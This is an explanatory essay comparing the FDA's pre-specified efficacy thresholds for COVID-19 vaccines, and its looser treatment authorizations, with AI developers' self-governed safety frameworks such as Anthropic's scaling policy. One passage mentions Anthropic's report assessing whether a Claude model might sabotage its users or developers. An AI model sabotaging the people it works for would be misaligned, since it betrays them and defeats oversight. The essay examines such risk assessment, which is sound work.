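# Who decides when there is enough evidence: emergency drug approval and AI safety compared

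## What is an evidence threshold, and who can set one?

In June 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told companies developing COVID-19 vaccines what trial result it would count as success. Moderna therefore knew the target five months before it sent the agency its data that November. AI developers mostly follow rules they set themselves. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether a new model is safe enough to release.

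An evidence threshold, or bar, is a stated level of evidence that a product must reach before a decision such as release can go ahead. A bar is pre-specified if whoever sets it writes it down before knowing the results. The FDA pre-specified its bar for vaccines. It is less clear whether Anthropic has such a bar.

The FDA decides which medicines and vaccines companies may sell in the United States. In a declared emergency, it can also grant an emergency use authorization (EUA), which lets people use a product it has not yet approved. The FDA's *Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020), a briefing document for the agency's outside advisers, lists the four legal conditions for an EUA. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, it must be "reasonable to believe" that the product may be effective, the known and potential benefits must outweigh the known and potential risks, and there must be no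 adequate, approved and available alternative. This standard is loose, since the law calls for data from well-controlled trials only "if available". But for vaccines, which would go to millions of healthy people, the FDA asked for at least one large trial showing safety and efficacy "in a clear and compelling manner".

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Many have published a safety framework, a policy that lays out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the first of these frameworks to September 2023 and counts twelve by December 2025 in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

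### Stating a danger and stating a test

Most safety frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in an AI model that are meant to trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. This describes the danger clearly enough, but it doesn't specify what testers should measure or what score is too high.

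That requires the tester to have a sufficiency criterion, a rule for deciding when tests or safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes a type of study that could support one. Researchers ask novices to simulate the main steps of a weapons attack, some with access to the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. A sufficiency criterion for this study would fix in advance how many novices must take part and how large a difference in success rates counts as crossing the threshold. Without such a rule, two honest people can disagree about whether the same result shows that the model is dangerous.

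The FDA set an evidence threshold for COVID-19 vaccine makers in *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020). It asked for a measured vaccine efficacy (the proportional reduction in disease among vaccinated participants compared with those given placebo) of at least 50%, with the bottom of the confidence interval above 30%. Even people who thought these were the wrong numbers could hardly argue about whether a vaccine had reached them once the data were in.

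Anthropic has a capability threshold but no sufficiency criterion. The company writes in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or on what safeguards would then be enough. It recommends instead that a developer make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, but acknowledges that different parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

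A decent reason for the gap is that AI tests go out of date quickly. Once every new model scores near the top of a benchmark, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and the Frontier Model Forum describes developers replacing such benchmarks with harder ones. A pass mark set two years ago might mean very little now. But the gap also causes problems. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It determined that the model had not, but added in its log of policy changes that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users or developers.

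### Four jobs

Someone has to set the threshold, run the tests, judge the results, and enforce the decision. One organization can do all four jobs, or several can divide them.

In Moderna's case, the FDA set the evidence threshold and Moderna ran the trial. The trial enrolled about 30,400 people at 99 sites in the United States and gave half of them the vaccine and half a placebo. FDA staff then reviewed the data and asked a committee of outside experts about the vaccine's benefits and risks. The agency was free to reject the committee's advice, and only the agency could grant or withhold the authorization.

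Drug approval is external in who sets the evidence threshold, judges the evidence and enforces the decision, but not in who does the testing. The company with the most to gain from a good result collects the evidence, so the regulator must be able to check what it receives. In *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2021), the FDA warned that it would decline to process requests if it could not verify the quality of the product, the conduct of the trials or the integrity of the data. Under time pressure, even this checking was incomplete. Moderna submitted its final efficacy analysis ten days before the advisers met, and the FDA acknowledged that it had not verified those data as fully as the interim results it had received a week earlier. It relied partly on the agreement between the two sets of results.

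Anthropic handles all four jobs internally. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to it, and the board approves them. Staff run the evaluations, with outside parties contributing "as appropriate". The same two officers then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead.

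If the two officers' case relies heavily on marginal risk (the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other AI systems already pose), the board and a separate governing trust must also approve the risk report. In some circumstances, the company must show a nearly unredacted report to outside reviewers, who may publish their disagreements. This can embarrass the company, but the policy gives the reviewers no power to stop a release. They are therefore not external arbiters, meaning bodies independent of the developer that judge whether a product has met the bar and can refuse it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends an appropriate separation between the teams that assess models and the teams that build them. This probably makes the tests more impartial, but both teams still work for the same employer.

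Anthropic thinks the best approach is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate, and it does not present its own arrangement as the ideal.

### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever judges the evidence can err by releasing a product that should have been held back (a false approval) or by holding back one that should have been released (a false refusal).

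In *Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*, a presentation to the advisory committee, the senior FDA vaccine official Doran Fink (2020) explained why mistakenly approving a safe but weakly effective vaccine could do more harm than good. People who felt protected might drop other precautions. A weak vaccine already in use could interfere with testing a better one. It could also become the standard of comparison for later vaccines, so that a product slightly worse than a poor one would pass, and the next might be slightly worse again. Fink called this "bio-creep".

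He also pointed out that the risk grows with the number of vaccines in trials unless the criteria are strict enough. Moderna's trial plan allowed at most a 2.5% chance, across all planned analyses, that a vaccine with a true efficacy of 30% would pass the statistical test by luck. If ten companies each tested a vaccine that weak under the same cap, the chance that at least one would pass could reach 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. A regulator with many candidates to assess therefore has to consider all of them together as well as each trial individually.

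The harm from false refusal was clear in 2020. By December 11, according to the FDA, COVID-19 had killed more than 296,000 people in the United States and more than 1.6 million worldwide. People died during every month spent waiting for better data on a vaccine that worked.

With a fixed amount of data, a stricter threshold means fewer false approvals and more false refusals. More data would reduce both, but collecting it takes time, and delay does more harm in an emergency. False approval also does more harm, because the product goes to millions of people within months, after a short period of observation (the FDA asked for a median of two months after the last dose). A rare side effect or fading protection may therefore be discovered only after a large part of the population has had the shot.

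No trial can settle how to weigh one mistake against the other, and experts disagreed about it. In *FDA to Require 50 Percent Efficacy for COVID-19 Vaccines*, a news report for *The Scientist*, Heidt found vaccine specialists divided over whether the FDA's level was too low or too high. The agency was not certain either. Its vaccines chief, Marion Gruber, asked the advisory committee whether the FDA had struck the right balance between safety and efficacy on one side and faster access on the other, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

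For an AI model, a false approval might mean releasing a system that helps someone kill many people, while a false refusal might mean withholding a useful system that would have hurt nobody. Anthropic argues that refusal does further harm when only one company refuses. If a careful developer paused while its rivals continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company gives this as its reason for dropping an earlier commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did.

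The argument is reasonable enough to take seriously, but it deserves some suspicion because it favors the course that also makes Anthropic money. The company says that the situation the argument describes has not yet arisen. The argument also concerns only a company that stops alone. The FDA applied the same standard to every company that wanted to sell a COVID-19 vaccine in the United States, so a maker that waited for stronger data did not have to fear that the agency would authorize a competitor's vaccine on weaker data.

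### Who judges, and who knows the bar

Most of the cases can be sorted by whether someone inside or outside the developer judges the evidence, and by whether anyone published a specific threshold before the results came in.

| | Specific bar published in advance | No specific bar published in advance |
|---|---|---|
| **External judge** | COVID-19 vaccines | COVID-19 treatments under EUA |
| **Internal judge** | xAI's Risk Management Framework | AI developers with no safety framework |

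The treatments are considered separately from the vaccines because the FDA warned that its vaccine recommendations did not necessarily apply to them. The FDA judged both, but the legal test for a treatment was only that it "may be effective", which sets no numerical threshold.

The AI examples fit less neatly. xAI is in the left-hand column because METR singles out xAI and Magic as developers that rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, but xAI commits itself only to thresholds that it "may utilize". By December 2025, twenty companies had joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, first agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, which called on them to publish frameworks of this kind. Only twelve frameworks had been published, so at least eight signatories had not published one and belonged in the lower right cell. Anthropic belongs partly in both lower cells, because it publishes its capability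 thresholds but has no fixed rule for deciding whether a model has crossed them.

Publishing an evidence threshold does not make it binding. The FDA labeled its vaccine guidance nonbinding, and it can refuse an EUA even when a product meets every legal condition. The agency could have authorized a vaccine that missed the published target or rejected one that met it, but it could not have done either quietly, because companies and outside scientists knew the target.

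A law can require developers to publish their thresholds without setting those thresholds itself. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, but the developers choose the thresholds.

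## What did the FDA require of COVID-19 vaccines, and how did trials work to it?

Two of the four legal conditions for an EUA were met before any company had results. The health secretary had declared in March 2020 that the virus could cause a serious or life-threatening disease, and there was no approved vaccine. The remaining questions were whether a vaccine "may be effective" and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. When Fink listed the conditions for the agency's advisers that October, he put question marks beside those two.

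Ordinary approval is harder to get than emergency authorization, because the company must demonstrate that its vaccine is "safe, pure and potent". Emergency authorization requires that a vaccine "may be effective", and on a generous reading, a vaccine meets that standard if it protects monkeys and produces antibodies in a few hundred people. The FDA closed most of this gap in two steps, both of which appear in its *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020), a briefing document for the same meeting.

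The first step was the guidance of June 30, 2020, which was mainly about ordinary approval. It set the 50% and 30% figures and also applied them to any interim analysis (a planned look at the data before the trial ends). The agency wrote little about EUAs, only that one might be appropriate once studies had demonstrated safety and effectiveness, and that it would decide case by case.

The second step came on October 6. After reports that the White House had blocked stricter rules, the agency published its terms for an EUA, according to Regulatory Focus' *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). A company needed:

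- a measured vaccine efficacy (VE) of at least 50%, with the lower bound of the adjusted confidence interval above 30%;
- a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, so that half the participants had reached that point;
- well over 3,000 vaccinated people whom the company had followed for at least a month for serious side effects;
- enough severe cases of COVID-19 to compare the two groups, which generally meant five or more in the placebo group.

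It also needed a good deal of manufacturing data, including at least three qualifying batches from each factory.

Pfizer began its large trial in late July, so it knew the efficacy requirement before it enrolled anyone. The FDA issued the safety terms during the trials, before the results. They probably surprised few companies, since the FDA had already been giving companies the same advice individually. Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, reported that Johnson & Johnson already seemed to be planning around two months of follow-up.

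### Why 50%?

The FDA chose the 50% figure because it was what the agency felt it could tolerate, not because a calculation produced it. "Can we show you some calculation of how we got there? No," said Peter Marks, who ran the FDA center responsible for vaccines, a week after the June guidance came out, on a call that Mezher (2020) covered in *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials*. If the figure were much below 50%, the lower bound would reach a level at which the vaccine might do very little. If it were 70% or 80%, enough people might catch the virus to produce herd immunity before a vaccine was available.

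Marks also thought that eradicating the virus would take a vaccine about 70% effective, given to at least 70% of the population, so he was knowingly prepared to accept a vaccine too weak to eradicate it. He had little precedent to go on, because the FDA does not usually put efficacy targets in its vaccine guidance.

The threshold could reasonably have been 45% or 60%, but it helped that the FDA set it before November. Any number it chose after seeing the first results would have looked like a judgment on a particular company.

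Fink wanted a floor partly to prevent bio-creep, a slide toward ever weaker vaccines. A rule in the June guidance shows how quickly this could happen. Once a proven vaccine exists, a company may test a new one against it instead of against a placebo. The new vaccine passes if the lower bound of its efficacy relative to the old one is above −10%, which means roughly that the trial has ruled out 10% more cases with the new vaccine than with the old one.

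Suppose the first vaccine has 50% efficacy, so vaccinated people have half the normal risk. If each successor is as weak as the rule allows, the risk rises to 55% of normal with the second vaccine, 60.5% with the third and 66.6% with the fourth, for an efficacy of about 33%. Starting from 95% efficacy, the same three steps end above 93%. This is a worst case, since a vaccine right at the margin would usually fail its trial, but it explains why the FDA worried so much about the first vaccine.

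The second number, the 30% lower bound, makes it less likely that a vaccine passes by luck, since a useless vaccine could show 50% efficacy in a small trial. Many trials only have to show that a product does better than nothing, which for a vaccine would mean a lower bound above zero. The FDA allowed that for secondary outcomes once a vaccine had passed on the main one, but for the main outcome it also wanted to exclude vaccines that worked only a little. The journal article *COVID-19 vaccine trials* notes that the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended the same two numbers.

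### Two months, 3,000 people and five severe cases

The two-month rule came from experience with other vaccines. Marks named three problems that can follow vaccination: Guillain-Barré syndrome (in which the immune system attacks the nerves), inflammation of the spinal cord, and inflammation of the blood vessels. They tend to appear within about six weeks to two months, he said at a conference covered in *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* (Mezher, 2020). With a median follow-up of two months, about half the participants would be past the period of greatest concern.

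The requirement for 3,000 people, the usual minimum for a preventive vaccine, was easier to meet because the COVID-19 trials were roughly ten times that size. The two-month follow-up requirement determined how soon a company could apply. Pfizer gave its two doses three weeks apart, so a participant needed nearly three months from the first injection to complete two months of follow-up after the second.

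The rule was also meant to let the FDA count cases from the period when only immune memory specific to the virus could be protecting people, and to give a first look at whether that protection faded. Shortly after an injection, the body's general defenses may briefly protect against any virus.

Some advisers thought two months was too short. Mezher (2020) reports in *FDA's COVID-19 vaccine adcomm raises questions as first readouts loom* that Sheldon Toubman, the consumer representative, pointed to the three months the WHO recommended for its own emergency procedure. Amanda Cohn of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) worried that a vaccine might look good at two months and then stop working. Fink replied that the agency was balancing better information against the chance to affect the pandemic in reasonable time. In slides summarizing the meeting, the FDA (2020) recorded broad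 agreement that the evidence for an EUA should not fall below the October standard, and some members' complaint that the follow-up was not long enough.

Those members had a point, because the first months turned out to be the best chance to compare vaccine with placebo. The FDA told companies that an EUA was not in itself a reason to end a blinded trial, in which participants do not know what they have received. Pfizer told the agency that it would want to let its placebo recipients have the vaccine. Janssen, Johnson & Johnson's vaccine arm, warned that unblinding could have "serious ramifications" for the science. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* (Mena Lora, Long and colleagues, 2023) reports that Moderna unblinded its participants and began offering the vaccine to the placebo group shortly after its EUA in December 2020.

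The severe cases addressed a different fear, that a vaccine might make the disease worse. This had happened in the 1960s with a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus, and lung damage had appeared in animal studies of some vaccines against SARS and MERS, two related coronaviruses. If a COVID-19 vaccine did the same, severe cases would be concentrated among the vaccinated, but one or two in the whole trial would be too few to show this. Five is also a small number, but it is informative if the split is lopsided. If the vaccine made no difference to severe disease, the chance that all five cases would fall in the placebo group is 1 in 32.

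Fink told the advisers that fewer than five might be acceptable if the efficacy and its lower bound were both exceptionally high and no vaccinated person had fallen severely ill. The terms were fairly precise but still left the agency some discretion, and Fink had not yet seen any results when he described how the agency might use it.

### What counted as a case

The requirement to prevent half of all cases depended on what counted as a case. The FDA recommended counting anyone with a laboratory-confirmed infection and at least one of eleven symptoms, ranging from shortness of breath to a runny nose. But it asked only that companies report this measure somewhere in their results. For the main outcome, they could choose symptomatic disease, severe disease, or infection with or without symptoms.

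Several advisers disliked the endpoint most companies had chosen, COVID-19 of any severity. Luigi Notarangelo of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases complained that the definitions were skewed toward mild disease and that most of the symptoms were subjective. It seems odd to judge a vaccine against a deadly disease by whether it prevents mild symptoms such as headaches.

Philip Krause, a senior FDA vaccine official, gave two reasons for not designing trials around severe cases. He said severe cases are so much rarer that such a trial might need to be almost ten times as big, and "we would never get a vaccine". He also said that no known vaccine works against mild disease without working better against severe disease, so 50% efficacy against mild illness very likely meant more than 50% against severe illness. The first reason is hard to dispute. The second assumed that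 COVID-19 vaccines would follow the pattern of earlier vaccines, and the trial results discussed below mostly support it.

### The arithmetic of a pass

Each trial compared how many people fell ill in two groups. If the groups are the same size and the company follows them for the same length of time, the FDA's percentages can be restated as the share of sick people who had the vaccine.

Set the risk in the placebo group at 1. The risk in the vaccine group is then 1 − VE, the total is 2 − VE, and the vaccine group's expected share of cases is

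(1 − VE) / (2 − VE).

If the vaccine and placebo groups are the same size, a useless vaccine leaves the vaccinated group with a 0.50 share of the cases. At 30% efficacy the share is 0.7/1.7, or 0.41. At 50% it is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, and at 95% it is about 0.05. The trial therefore has to show convincingly that the share is below 0.41, with an observed share no higher than 0.33.

Pfizer built the FDA's 30% figure into its analysis using a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumption and updates it as data come in. *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* (Wei, Wang and Yin, 2022) reports that the company's starting assumption was a weak one, centered on a 0.4118 share of cases in the vaccine group, which corresponds to 30% efficacy.

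The confidence interval for vaccine efficacy helps show how many cases a trial needs to be convincing. Wei and colleagues compare five ways of calculating it. The easiest to do by hand approximates the lower bound of an ordinary 95% interval as 1 − RR × exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)), where RR is the risk in the vaccine group divided by the risk in the placebo group, and a and b are the numbers of cases in the two groups.

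If a trial records 150 cases, 50 in the vaccine group and 100 in the placebo group, the risk ratio is 0.5 and the measured efficacy is 50%. The square root is 0.173 and the multiplier is 1.40. Multiplying the risk ratio by 1.40 gives 0.702, so the lower bound is 29.8%, just below the FDA's 30% threshold. If one of the 50 cases in the vaccine group had occurred in the placebo group instead, the vaccine would have passed.

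| Total cases | Vaccine v placebo | Measured VE | Lower bound | At least 50%? | Bound above 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 v 40 | 50.0% | 14.5% | Yes | No |
| 150 | 50 v 100 | 50.0% | 29.8% | Yes | No |
| 150 | 49 v 101 | 51.5% | 31.8% | Yes | Yes |
| 300 | 100 v 200 | 50.0% | 36.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 300 | 106 v 194 | 45.4% | 30.8% | No | Yes |

The two requirements are equally hard to meet at about 153 cases. With fewer cases, the lower bound is the harder test, and a vaccine needs a measured efficacy above 50% to pass. With 60 cases, it needs about 60%. Once there are more than 153 cases, the 50% floor is the harder test. A company can improve its lower bound by waiting for more cases, but waiting doesn't systematically change the measured efficacy. Without the floor, a company that waited long enough could have passed with a vaccine whose true efficacy was 35%.

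The number of participants doesn't appear in the formula. Companies recruited tens of thousands of people because most of them wouldn't catch the disease during the trial. CureVac, a German company, assumed that 0.15% of its placebo group would fall ill each month, so it planned to enroll 36,500 people to collect 160 cases in about nine months.

When planning their trials, companies also had to assume that their vaccine was better than the 50% minimum. If the true efficacy is exactly 50%, the measured figure will fall below 50% about half the time, however big the trial is. CureVac assumed a true efficacy of 60% and calculated that 160 cases would give it a 90% chance of getting the lower bound above 30%.

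A company that wants to look at the data early must also make the test at each look a little stricter, which is what the FDA meant by "adjusted". Each look is another chance to pass by luck, and the stricter test keeps the overall risk the same. CureVac planned two interim analyses, so it had to use a 95.826% interval instead of a 95% one for its final result.

### Pfizer's 8 and CureVac's 83

Pfizer counted 8 cases in its vaccine group and 162 in its placebo group, which gives an efficacy of 95%, with a lower bound of about 90% by the formula above. Moderna's result was similar, and both vaccines easily met the FDA's requirements.

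*ALL-IN meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2025) shows how strong this evidence is by treating the trial as a series of bets against the claim that the vaccine is only 30% effective. You start with €1. Before each new case, you bet a third of your money that the patient had the vaccine and two-thirds that the patient had a placebo, because those are the shares of cases expected in each group if the vaccine is 50% effective. The payouts are set to be fair if the vaccine is 30% effective, so a correct bet on the vaccine group pays 1/0.41, or about 2.4 times the stake, and a correct bet on the placebo group pays 1/0.59, or about 1.7 times.

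Each case among the vaccinated therefore multiplies your money by 0.81 (a third of roughly 2.4), and each case in the placebo group multiplies it by 1.13. If the vaccine really is 30% effective, the game is fair and on average you end up with what you started with. A large fortune is a sign that the 30% claim is false. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning €1 into €40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%, the same risk of a false pass that conventional vaccine trials usually allow.

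Pfizer's cases give 0.81⁸ × 1.13¹⁶², which with unrounded factors is about €118 million.

CureVac's final analysis, in June 2021, included 83 cases in the vaccine group and 145 in the placebo group. The same calculation gives €1.84. Ter Schure and Grünwald estimate an efficacy of 43% from these counts, with an interval from 25.3% to 57.1%. Because the interval includes 30%, they conclude that the trial "lost".

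CureVac correctly reported an efficacy of 48%. The peer-reviewed report by Kremsner, Ahuad Guerrero and colleagues (2021), *Efficacy and safety of the CVnCoV SARS-CoV-2 mRNA vaccine candidate*, gives the same case counts as the company and shows why the efficacy is five percentage points higher than those counts alone suggest. The vaccine group, which had 83 cases, was observed for 1,735 person-years and the placebo group for only 1,570, so the vaccine group had about 10% more time in which to fall ill. Dividing cases by time gives about 48 cases per thousand person-years in the vaccine group and 92 in the placebo group, which is an efficacy of 48.2%.

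The imbalance probably arose because other vaccines were already available. Participants who became eligible for one could ask which group they were in, and the analysis stopped counting them once they found out. Those who learned that they had received a saline placebo had more reason to get vaccinated. Ter Schure and Grünwald say that they assumed equal follow-up, which was reasonable for Pfizer's trial but is misleading for this one.

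The correction changes which requirement the vaccine failed. The official interval, also given in the EU Clinical Trials Register's *Clinical Trial Results* (2022), is 31.0% to 61.4%. The lower bound was one percentage point above the required 30%, but the measured efficacy of 48.2% was 1.8 points below the required 50%. With three fewer cases in the vaccine group, the measured efficacy would have been 50.1%.

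Adjusting the odds for the unequal follow-up improves the betting score too, but only to about €11, well short of €40. The two methods therefore disagree on whether CureVac showed that its vaccine was more than 30% effective. The betting method is stricter in a case like this because it lets researchers check the data as often as they like, while CureVac's test allowed only the checks the company had planned. Neither method is wrong, but a company that could choose between them afterward would choose the one that favored its vaccine, so a pre-specified bar has to name the statistical method as well as the number.

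CureVac's interim and final results show how the number of cases affects the lower bound. The interim analysis found an efficacy of 47% from 134 cases and failed its statistical test, according to the company statement carried by Gesundheitsindustrie BW, a German industry portal. Two weeks later, the final analysis passed with nearly the same efficacy, 48%, but with 228 cases. That was 68 more than the 160 in the original plan, as CureVac (2021) acknowledged. With 160 cases and the same efficacy, the lower bound would have been about 28%.

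The change has a fairly innocent explanation, although it looks suspicious. Kremsner and colleagues write that the company amended the plan before its second interim analysis because fewer cases than expected were moderate or severe, and it needed more cases overall to study those. Still, the trial shows how extra data can help a mediocre vaccine meet the lower-bound requirement, and how the 50% minimum can rule it out anyway.

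Strictly speaking, CureVac was entitled to announce that it had met its "statistical success criteria", because its own protocol required only a lower bound above 30%. Kremsner and colleagues mention the 50% minimum as a WHO recommendation. The FDA never had to rule on the vaccine, because CureVac ran the trial in Europe and Latin America and applied to the European regulator, which took a different position on minimum efficacy.

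CureVac's headline result was an efficacy of 52.5% in people aged 18 to 60, with a lower bound of 36.2%. Those numbers would satisfy both of the FDA's requirements. CureVac had planned from the start to report results by age, so it had not searched the data for a favorable subgroup. But the FDA's requirements applied to the main outcome, which covered all participants. Most failed trials contain some subgroup with favorable results, so an agency that accepted the best subgroup instead could end up passing most of them.

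There are decent arguments that 48% understates the efficacy of this vaccine. Only 3% of sequenced cases came from the original strain, whereas Pfizer and Moderna ran their main analyses before the new variants had spread widely. CureVac also used a broad definition of a case and reminded participants twice a week to report symptoms, so almost 80% of its cases were mild. Efficacy against moderate-to-severe disease was 70.7%, which fits Krause's claim that vaccines work better against more severe illness. The vaccine might well have passed with a narrower definition of a case.

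If there had been no other vaccine, rejecting this one for falling 1.8 points short would have been a painful decision. But by mid-2021 there were much better vaccines, and CureVac dropped this one to work on its successors.

### Five trials on one plan

The US government backed five large trials of vaccines from Moderna, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson, Novavax and Sanofi, and coordinated them through a new body called the COVID-19 Prevention Network. Pfizer's trial was not one of them. The companies sponsored and ran the trials but agreed on much of the design with government scientists, and European and American regulators often attended the discussions.

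According to Mena Lora and colleagues, the trials used the same definitions of mild, moderate, severe and critical disease, based on CDC criteria. They also harmonized their statistical analysis, with each trial designed around a vaccine efficacy of 50% to 60%, with a lower bound of 30%, and about 150 cases. The laboratories calibrated their antibody tests to a common WHO scale.

The five trials also shared a single data and safety monitoring board, a group of independent experts who can see during a trial which participants got the vaccine. Each trial normally has its own board, but sharing one let the same eleven people use what they had learned from one vaccine when something unusual turned up with another.

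All five vaccines passed comfortably, although not equally so.

| Company | Doses | VE at main analysis (95% interval) | VE at end of blinded phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | 2 | 94.1% (89.3–96.8) | 93.2% |
| Novavax | 2 | 90.4% (82.9–94.6) | not available |
| AstraZeneca | 2 | 74.0% (65.3–80.5) | 67.0% |
| Johnson & Johnson | 1 | 66.9% (59.0–73.4) | 56.3% |
| Sanofi | 2 | 64.7% (46.6–77.2) | not available |

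These results are only partly comparable because the trials took place under different conditions and counted cases differently. Moderna enrolled its participants in the United States before any major variant had been reported there. Sanofi started after several other vaccines were already in use, and tested a version adapted to a later strain. Only Johnson & Johnson left mild cases out of its main outcome. Novavax started counting cases a week after the second dose, and Moderna two weeks after. A gap as large as that between 94% and 67% probably reflects a real difference between the vaccines, but the difference between AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson could easily come from where and when the trials took place.

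Because the trials shared a design, each vaccine had to meet the same requirement, measured in nearly the same way. Researchers could also combine data from all 136,382 participants, more than 2,500 of whom had documented COVID-19, to study questions no single trial could answer, such as which antibody levels correlate with protection or how well vaccines work in people with HIV.

The last column shows a limit of any test applied at one moment. The efficacy of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine fell by more than ten percentage points by the end of its blinded phase, which Mena Lora and colleagues attributed to both fading immunity and new variants. It stayed above 50%, but Cohn had worried about this sort of decline.

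Meeting the FDA's thresholds did not guarantee authorization. AstraZeneca's vaccine comfortably exceeded both, but it had not received an EUA in the United States when Mena Lora and colleagues wrote their account.

### The bar, the money and the networks

The FDA's published standard probably deserves only part of the credit for all this. It gave the companies in the five trials a clear target, but they also had billions of dollars of public money and a ready-made system for running trials. All three arrived within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

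Government funding clearly sped up vaccine development. Companies usually finish one stage of development before paying for the next, because most products fail. The government took on much of that financial risk, so companies could expand manufacturing during the trials. Even a well-chosen efficacy threshold would not have persuaded a company to do this with its own money.

The government assembled the COVID-19 Prevention Network from existing groups, several of which had spent decades running HIV trials. This gave the five trials the capacity to enroll people at between 86 and 130 sites each. The virus was also so widespread that trials needing 150 cases could finish quickly.

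Enrollment in the trials shows fairly clearly how the regulator's power differed from the funder's. The FDA "strongly encouraged" companies to enroll the racial and ethnic groups that the pandemic had hit hardest, but Fink told the advisers that the agency had never had requirements of this kind. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist on the committee, found it disappointing that the FDA could not insist on this when the public was paying. The network could insist, and it set enrollment targets and at times paused the enrollment of White participants until other groups had caught up. Across four of the trials, racial and ethnic minorities made up 47% of participants at the network's US sites.

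The two companies outside the American trial network, Pfizer and CureVac, also built their analyses around the 30% efficacy figure in the FDA's standard. Pfizer enrolled more than 43,000 people, while CureVac had no sites in the United States. But the WHO was recommending the same numbers, and CureVac's scientists cite the WHO for them, so it is hard to say how much the FDA influenced these choices. CureVac also had public support. The German government funded it, and BioPharma-Reporter notes that the European Commission had secured up to 405 million doses of its vaccine before the trial began.

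COVID-19 treatments, unlike the vaccines, had no numerical target to meet. Ter Schure and Grünwald point out that most countries had no strategy for finding treatments, and that many of the trials asked poor questions or used poor designs. Because work on treatments often lacked coordination as well as a target, its problems don't show what a target alone would have fixed.

Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines, with 95% efficacy, would have passed whether the threshold was 50%, 60% or 80%. The FDA's terms mattered more for the design of the trials: how many cases to wait for, how long to follow participants, and which result would count. They would also have mattered for CureVac's vaccine, which was close to the threshold, had the company applied in the United States.

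Because the guidance was nonbinding, a company could have asked the FDA to accept less than it recommended. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA head, predicted in October 2020 that none would try, Mezher reports. The companies needed the public to trust their vaccines, and Gottlieb thought the FDA's approval would help most with that. Marks had said in July that nothing scared him more than a third to a half of Americans being hesitant to take a COVID-19 vaccine.

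## What happened when the regulator's own bar was vague, contested or changed?

The FDA also judged COVID-19 treatments in 2020, but without a numerical target, and two of its decisions went badly. In March it authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, and in June it revoked the authorization. In August it authorized plasma from recovered patients, but large trials later found that the plasma didn't help most hospitalized patients. Having an outside judge did not guarantee a sound decision, and the FDA was not very separate from the requester, because both requests came from its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS).

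### Hydroxychloroquine

The March 28 authorization let doctors give hydroxychloroquine or a close relative, chloroquine, from the national stockpile to hospitalized patients who could not join a trial. The FDA (2020) listed the original evidence for this decision in a memorandum explaining its later reversal. Both drugs worked against the virus in laboratory cells. A brief Chinese report on 100 patients described improvement with chloroquine but did not specify the comparison group. In a small French study, patients who took hydroxychloroquine had less virus after six days than a comparison group, but the researchers had not assigned the treatment at random.

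The FDA reasoned that less virus would probably mean less illness, and that doctors already knew the drugs' side effects. That was enough to meet the "may be effective" standard, though it would have been far from enough for a vaccine.

The authorization lasted 79 days. On June 5 the British RECOVERY trial, which assigned hospital patients to treatments at random, announced that it had stopped testing hydroxychloroquine. Among 1,542 patients on the drug, 25.7% had died, compared with 23.5% of 3,132 patients on usual care. Even at the favorable end of the confidence interval, the drug would have cut the death rate by only 2%. A randomized trial of 150 patients also found that the drug did not clear the virus faster, which removed the original reason for optimism.

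Part of the case had been weak from the start, and the FDA could in principle have worked this out in March. Papers predicting an antiviral effect relied on the high concentrations the drugs reach in lung tissue. FDA pharmacologists rechecked the predictions and decided that only the drug outside the cells should count, because that was what the laboratory tests had measured. By that standard, the authorized doses were far too low to work, and a high enough dose would have been toxic.

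The authorization also produced little evidence. Its terms required doctors to report each patient's outcome. By late May the stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine, though nobody knew how many had reached patients. The government had outcomes for 1,763 patients and no untreated group to compare them to, so the reports could not substitute for a trial.

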